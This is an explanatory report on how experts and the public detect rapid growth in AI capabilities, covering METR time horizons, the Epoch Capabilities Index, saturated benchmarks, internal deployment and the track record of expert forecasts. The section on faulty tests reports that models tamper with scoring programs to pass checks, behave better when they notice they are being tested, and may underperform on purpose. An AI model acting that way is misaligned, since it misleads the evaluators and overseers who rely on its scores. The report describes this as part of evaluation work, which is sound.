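# How experts and the public detect and respond to rapid growth in AI capabilities

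## What counts as rapid capability growth, and who is trying to detect it?

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do, such as writing software, solving mathematical problems or finding security holes in a computer network. The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. Outsiders are people without routine access to a developer's unreleased models and internal data. They include most of the ministers, professors and reporters who have to judge how fast AI is advancing.

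### Level, rate and acceleration

People who say "rapid AI progress" may mean that models are already very capable (level), that they are improving fast (rate), or that the improvement is itself speeding up (acceleration). Each claim needs different evidence. A model's win in a mathematics competition is evidence about its level. Measuring a rate takes at least two scores on the same scale, from models released at different times. Detecting acceleration takes at least three, and in practice many more, because no test is exact.

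Here are invented scores for the best model of three imaginary developers, on a scale with no upper limit.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gain in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Birch | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Cedar | 20 | 22 | 26 | 34 | 2, 4, 8 |

Alder has by far the best model but is barely improving it. Birch improves fastest, but by a steady ten points a year, so its progress is not accelerating, even if each new model looks impressive. Cedar has the weakest model and has never gained as much in a year as Birch, but only Cedar's progress is accelerating. If its yearly gain kept doubling, it would overtake both of the others in year 7. Four scores cannot show that the doubling will continue, and they are weak evidence that it has happened at all. If the year 4 test overstated Cedar's score by four points and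 the true score was 30, its yearly gains would be 2, 4 and 4, with no acceleration in the last year.

The same problem arose with a real model in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers often track progress with a capability index, which gives each model one score estimated from many benchmarks. On the best-known index, kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, a faster trend began in early 2024. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), reported outside estimates that put Mythos on that trend. But Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and according to a forum analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), its scores followed a straight line until Mythos, then rose about 8 points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The 8-point figure was read by eye from Anthropic's graph,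 and a single model is weak evidence that the trend has changed. Still, the same release could be called "on trend" or "an acceleration" depending on whose scores one used.

### Benchmarks, and models that outsiders do not see

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) explains that models soon do very well on almost any new test. Once the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure further improvement. Someone then writes a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, which makes it hard to track progress over the long term. The time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, is one attempt to solve this problem. High scores can also make models seem more useful than they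 are. By 2018, Second Thoughts notes, language models had beaten humans on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

Another limit is that outsiders can only test models they have access to. Developers first make new models available only within the company, a practice known as internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be available inside the developer first, and some never to be released. They also quote the finding of the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Delays between training and release are not new. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and during that time the public's idea of the best existing model was out of date.

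How developers use these models matters as much as the delay. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. The fullest introduction to it, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), presents the findings of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Participants came from developers, government, universities and civil society. Most of the automation the paper describes is fairly mundane. Models write and debug code, filter training data and grade other models' answers. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

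Such anecdotes do not prove acceleration. Suppose that coding takes up half of a 100-day research project and that AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 55 days, because the other 50 days of work are unchanged. The team is about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues use it in one of their scenarios, in which automation spreads but the work that AI cannot do sets the pace. In a more dramatic scenario, each generation of models takes over a larger share of the work, including the former bottlenecks, and the gains compound. The difference is easy to miss in the early data. A single lasting speed-up would raise Birch's rate from 10 points a year to 20, where it would stay, while compounding would keep raising the rate.

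That compounding process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable systems, which build more capable ones still. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defined RSI loosely as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", which covers much of what developers already do with human researchers in charge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Because the definitions differ, two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

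### Who is watching, and what they can see

A developer's own staff are best placed to detect rapid capability growth. They see scores for unreleased models, know how the company divides its computing power between projects, and notice which parts of their job they no longer do themselves. Toner and colleagues value researchers' impressions as evidence but warn that these sometimes mislead. Staff can feel that they are working much faster even when the company's models aren't improving any faster. They also have inside information about only their own company.

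Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test models or review a developer's evidence. The most important one here is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and, according to its *Featured Research* page, takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from the AI agents that developers use internally. Evaluators can see a great deal under these arrangements, but only what the developer agrees to show, and they may not be free to disclose it. Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at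 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

Academics and forecasters work mainly from public material. They run benchmarks on released models, fit trend lines, and survey or interview people who know more than they do. Some of those people expect less material to be public in the future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant called internal-only deployment a big risk factor because "there's just less information". The sample is small, and others in the study gave reasons to expect more disclosure, since companies want revenue from their best models, employees leak, and the industry likes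 to boast.

Governments could in principle learn more than any other outsider, since they can ask in private and can sometimes compel an answer. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has voluntary technical partnerships with developers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists a model's internal uses, its evaluation results and reports of incidents as the information regulators would need to oversee internal deployment. Much of this information is a trade secret backed by expensive research, so developers have legitimate commercial reasons to resist sharing it.

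Journalists, investors and the public are furthest from AI development. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, a wire story of 5 November 2026, reported that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the AI companies. Reporters can add to this with interviews and leaks. Investors have a financial stake in how fast capabilities are growing. When the story ran, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever. Companies' wish to attract investment can also affect what they disclose, and Toner and colleagues list it among the reasons a company might share information selectively. Most other people notice AI progress when a product starts working better. Because new models are released at intervals, even steady progress can look to them like a long pause followed by a sudden jump.

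### Why the information gap can widen

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows something important that the other does not. The seller of a house may know that the cellar floods, while a buyer who visits on a dry day cannot tell. A surveyor could help if the seller let them into the cellar. AI developers and outsiders are in much the same position. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that outside observers and policy makers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens within the companies.

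An unreleased AI model can help build the next one. If this speeds up research, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know grows even if the developer waits no longer to release its models. Suppose a developer releases each model six months after finishing it. At 10 points of progress a year, the public is always 5 points behind. If the pace doubles, the same delay leaves the public 10 points behind. If the developer also holds back its best research tool for a full year because it is too valuable to share with competitors, the public is 20 points behind. Toner and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which research accelerates enormously in secret and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to act in the world.

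It is unclear how closely reality resembles this, but a mild version may already have occurred. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. He thinks the unreleased models' scores rule that out. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher he quotes, goes further and says the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. Both were commenting on scores that were public only because Anthropic let METR publish them.

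### From a change to a response

Growth in AI capabilities leads to a response only if the pace changes, someone measures the change, other people believe the measurement, and someone acts on it. Any of these steps can fail on its own.

The change may never come. Even if developers hand more and more research to AI, the remaining human work could keep progress at the same pace, as in the coding example. The workshop participants did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

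A change may also go unmeasured. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the upper end of AI research, meaning coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. An improvement there could show up late or only indirectly. A faulty test can also cause the opposite error by showing an acceleration that did not happen.

Whether people believe a measurement depends on more than its quality. Those who most need convincing often cannot inspect the data, and McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Prior expectations also affect how people interpret evidence. At the workshop, people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could each explain why contrary evidence was temporary.

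People who accept that AI is advancing quickly may still disagree about what to do. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow improvements to its models. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump did not. Some responses make sense whether or not progress is accelerating. If a model can break into hospital networks, hospitals have reason to strengthen their defences whether the model took one year to build or five.

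## How do outsiders measure the pace, and where do the measurements fail?

Most outside estimates of the pace of AI progress come from time horizons or capability indexes. Both show that models have improved very quickly for years. They are much worse at detecting an acceleration within a few months of its start.

### How the time horizon works

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over it in April 2026 for signs that the boom was speeding up or tapering off. METR had about 30 staff at the time.

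Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began by timing people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between a second and 30 hours. One very short task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded (a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of one very slow person). Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no measured time.

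AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

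An imaginary model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, should succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so that a straight line means a constant doubling time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The line fitted to all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

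People often misread the result. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so it doesn't apply to each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project. On some of METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

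### The latest horizons

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1. Using the revised tasks, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the original figure. Later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
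|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes, so whether February 2026 brought a leap depends on which measure one uses. Both measures jumped with the next model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as about four hours.

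METR's most recent evidence is a report of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none of them useful.

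### One score from many benchmarks

Different models are tested on different benchmarks, and the meaning of a 60% score varies from one benchmark to another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts these scores on a common scale. Epoch gives each model a number for capability, and gives each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with capability. It chooses the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. Because many models share some benchmarks, Epoch can compare even two models that have none in common.

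In this invented example, a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and 73% on a test 10 points easier.

| Model | Capability | Easy test (difficulty 120) | Hard test (difficulty 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 130 | 73% | 27% |
| Fir | 150 | 95% | 73% |
| Hazel | 170 | 99% | 95% |

Each model is 20 points better than the last. Scores on the easy test rise by 22 percentage points and then by 4, while the second gain on the hard test is 22. Someone with only the easy test might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

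Epoch scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 the rate has been about 14 points a year, with no clear further change in the public models. The top of the list goes out of date quickly, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by 4 December.

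The two methods offer a rough check on each other. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the recent estimates from METR's chart. Some agreement is expected, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

According to the Indian Express, METR estimated that Anthropic's own index, which includes unreleased models, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

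### How long a change of pace stays hidden

Suppose the best model today has a horizon of one hour. On a slow trend, horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to early 2025, and on a fast trend, they double every four months.

| Months from now | Slow trend | Fast trend | Fast divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 minutes | 101 minutes | 1.2 |
| 6 | 109 minutes | 170 minutes | 1.6 |
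| 9.3 | 151 minutes | 302 minutes | 2.0 |
| 12 | 197 minutes | 480 minutes | 2.4 |

After T months, the fast trend has doubled T/4 times and the slow one T/7 times. The fast trend reaches twice the level of the slow one when it has doubled one more time, which happens after 28/3, or about 9.3, months.

Measurement error is about as large as that gap. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. (A correction in March lowered the estimate to the 4.9 hours in the earlier table.) If a new model had the same estimate and interval, and 320 minutes lay on the fast trend, the slow trend's value would fall outside the interval only about eight and a half months after the trends diverged. If 320 minutes lay on the slow trend, the fast trend's value would take about eleven months to fall outside it. Until then, one model's result could not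 distinguish the two trends, even if their starting point were known exactly.

When several models are measured on the same tasks, tasks that happen to be easy for AI raise every model's horizon together, so the trend line shifts but keeps its slope. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted their doubling time more than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

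An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the line. If the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, those tasks would appear to take less time than a typical professional would need. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this 2-to-30-minute range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached about 40 minutes. The uneven scale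 could explain some of the speed-up that people noticed around 2024, but not all of it. From o1 to GPT-5, which reached about three hours in August 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above the 30-minute mark.

### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. When a model completes nearly all of the tasks, the results barely constrain the upper end of the estimate, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 60 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee (2026) quotes him in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

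METR knew that its tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. Its January revision had more long tasks, but only 5 of the 31 had measured human times. Even this larger set was nearly saturated within weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. In May METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours could look much the same as one with a horizon of 80, so the chart was least informative about the models people most wanted to compare. Long tasks are slow and expensive to make. To time a single 40-hour task properly, METR has to pay several professionals for a working week each, and some of them will fail the task.

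Another group, which studies what models can do without first writing out their reasoning, met the same problem with a different set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon under that restriction between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because the model completed nearly all the tasks.

Models can reach the top of ordinary benchmarks even faster. Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated. Between those dates, Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The improvement is far too large for the corrections to explain, but two scores are not enough to tell when in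 those 14 months progress was fastest.

### Faulty tests and models that cheat

A benchmark can also stop measuring progress well before models reach 100%. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real software problems for models to fix. OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59% had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the test. A model that fixed everything correctly could score only about 84%, and its developer's progress would seem to have levelled off. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Together, these faults make both rises and falls in the score hard to interpret.

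Cheating is harder to correct for. A model sometimes finds a way to pass the automatic check without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. METR uses software to look for cheating and then has several people review the suspicious attempts. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At one doubling every four months, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered neither figure robust.

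A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it the task, lets it take actions and manages what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. On its launch day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Both scores were far above the best score in March, about 0.5%, and in OpenAI's launch announcement Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the model a "meaningful step change". But the foundation treats only the 62.7% as comparable between developers, and the higher score reflects OpenAI's software as well as its model.

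Models also increasingly notice that they are being tested. METR's progress report describes this as typical and says that models behave better when they notice. METR worries mainly about tests of how a model chooses to behave, but it also looks for deliberate underperformance on tests of ability, which would make progress appear slower than it is. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this underperformance, though they could still miss some cases.

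### Tests and everyday work

The sharpest criticism of the time horizon concerns the kind of work it covers. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived, and the human testers too few and unrepresentative, for anyone to infer much from the chart about AI replacing workers. Few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources, and none involve dealing with other people or AI agents. METR accepts much of this, and has found that models do substantially worse when a person judges all of their work than when a program checks the result.

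This discount affects measurements of pace only if it changes over time. If models always managed only a tenth of the benchmark length in everyday work, the doubling time would be the same. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that the discount is constant, since models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. The horizons differed widely between fields, but the trends were again exponential.

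Naam thinks the discount is growing. He compares horizons projected from capability scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google at 80% success, less than one-thirtieth as long as projected. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied.

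The same company's data look different at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two groups puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. This calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks. It suggests that in everyday research, too, the agents' horizons were much shorter than on benchmarks but grew almost as fast. The agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time may be improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

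Evaluators have begun trying measures that don't rely on task length. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending up to which an AI agent gets more improvement per dollar than a human researcher. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Because the measure counts gains in money, a model cannot reach the top of it as it can with a fixed list of tasks. However, the trial covered only one contest, and METR considers even the human cost very uncertain.

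In November OpenAI proposed another common measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI applies it to base models, before the training that teaches them to reason and follow instructions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity even though GPT-5.2 can do far more. Developers also split text into units differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

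### Too little time and access

Even a good test takes time to run. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon estimate, because it has to set up the model, rerun attempts that broke down and check for cheating. Some evaluators now get only days with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Harder tests also cost more. One company wanted to build a cybersecurity benchmark around unpublished flaws, and would have had to compete with governments to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

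These limits leave gaps in the record. In early September 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon. METR chooses what to test based partly on risk and partly on its capacity, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the best models. If the missing models were unusually strong or weak, the trend line would be wrong even if every test were accurate.

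Evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

### Compute, power and revenue

Outsiders can see some of what goes into AI without a developer's permission. Data centres are large, take a long time to build and use enormous amounts of electricity. Epoch's September 2026 ranking put the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* treats continued rapid growth in data-centre spending as a sign of the resources available for AI and of the big companies' confidence.

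Such figures are an early sign of how much computing power future models could use. They can also help explain a change of pace. If capabilities speed up while spending does not, something else must be responsible, such as better methods or help from AI itself. When both speed up, the cause is less clear. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. But a building's power supply doesn't show how its computing is split between research and serving customers, or how efficiently the researchers use their share.

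Revenue is a useful measure of progress because customers pay for results rather than test scores. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. But sales can triple without any change in the model if more offices start using the product. Customers also take time to adopt a better model, and a model that the developer uses only internally brings in no sales.

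*What Indicators Should We Watch* says that AI speeding up AI research is probably the most important sign, but that people outside the leading developers probably won't be able to see it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to change the world gradually. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with Cotra, he said it would be strong evidence against his view if a look inside the companies showed staff rapidly handing AI systems broad authority, including control of significant amounts of money.

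## How well have experts predicted the pace?

Because measurements of AI progress are slow and noisy, people who have to plan ahead also rely on expert forecasts. Researchers have collected these since 2016, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. Experts badly underestimated the progress of language models in 2021 and 2022. Their later forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others, depending on what was being predicted and who made the forecast.

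### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay or beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. The 352 respondents had all published at one of two leading conferences. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, later checked their median forecasts against events and found that six milestones had arrived early and six late. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that progress had been slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language, including programming.

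Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and 740 respondents. This time nine milestones arrived before the median forecast, and none arrived on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. Respondents also expected AI to reach championship level at poker in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019.

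Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than a specific date. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their dates, and would have moved six years if they had always said "about six years from now". The habit didn't make the 2016 forecasts less accurate, because several of the milestones really were about six years away.

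Wording matters even more for distant events. When Grace asked in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061, but it was 2138 when she asked about every occupation. By the 2023 survey, the date for tasks had moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the date for all labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures in a review for the think tank RAND, which language models mostly drafted and the human researchers checked. Since wording alone changed the 2023 answer by 69 years, the direction in which such answers move is more informative than the dates.

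### Contests on benchmarks

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The contestants were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting many kinds of events. They predicted the best scores AI models would reach by mid-2022 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and on MATH, a set of problems from high-school math competitions.

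| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt's forecast had been even lower. His forecasts the next year, made in mid-2022 for July 2023, were much better. The actual scores fell near the middle of the ranges he predicted, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

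The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. The answers to 38 of its short-term questions are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The specialists' initial forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 was much higher than the superforecasters', but they lowered it after discussion, and both groups' final forecasts were between $100 million and $180 million. Cotra wrote in 2023 that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

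### What the current expert panel expects

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, which it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Members of the public answer many of the same questions.

In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The section had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. A reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the four leading models had each solved one problem but had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median forecast for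 2026 amounted to about two, so the experts were wrong by only three problems.

The same problem appeared sooner in the panel's time-horizon forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the rise expected over eight months appeared before the survey closed. Naam's figure of about four hours for the same model would exceed both forecasts.

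Experts also expected a long wait for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Their median date was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in September 2027. An expert who chose 2030 either expected progress to slow sharply, expected METR to have trouble measuring it, or had not extrapolated the trend.

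The panel forecasts even slower progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defines AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

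### Objections to LEAP

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario describes little or no progress, and labeling such achievements "slow" may lead respondents to expect more progress. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that respondents only had to pick the closest scenario, so the slow one also covered slower outcomes, and that some thought it had already arrived. Nobody can tell how much the labels affected the answers without also asking the question with different scenarios.

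The post's complaint about probabilities led to a correction. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute reported their average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. In December 2025 the institute reworded its report to give the figure as a share of panelists.

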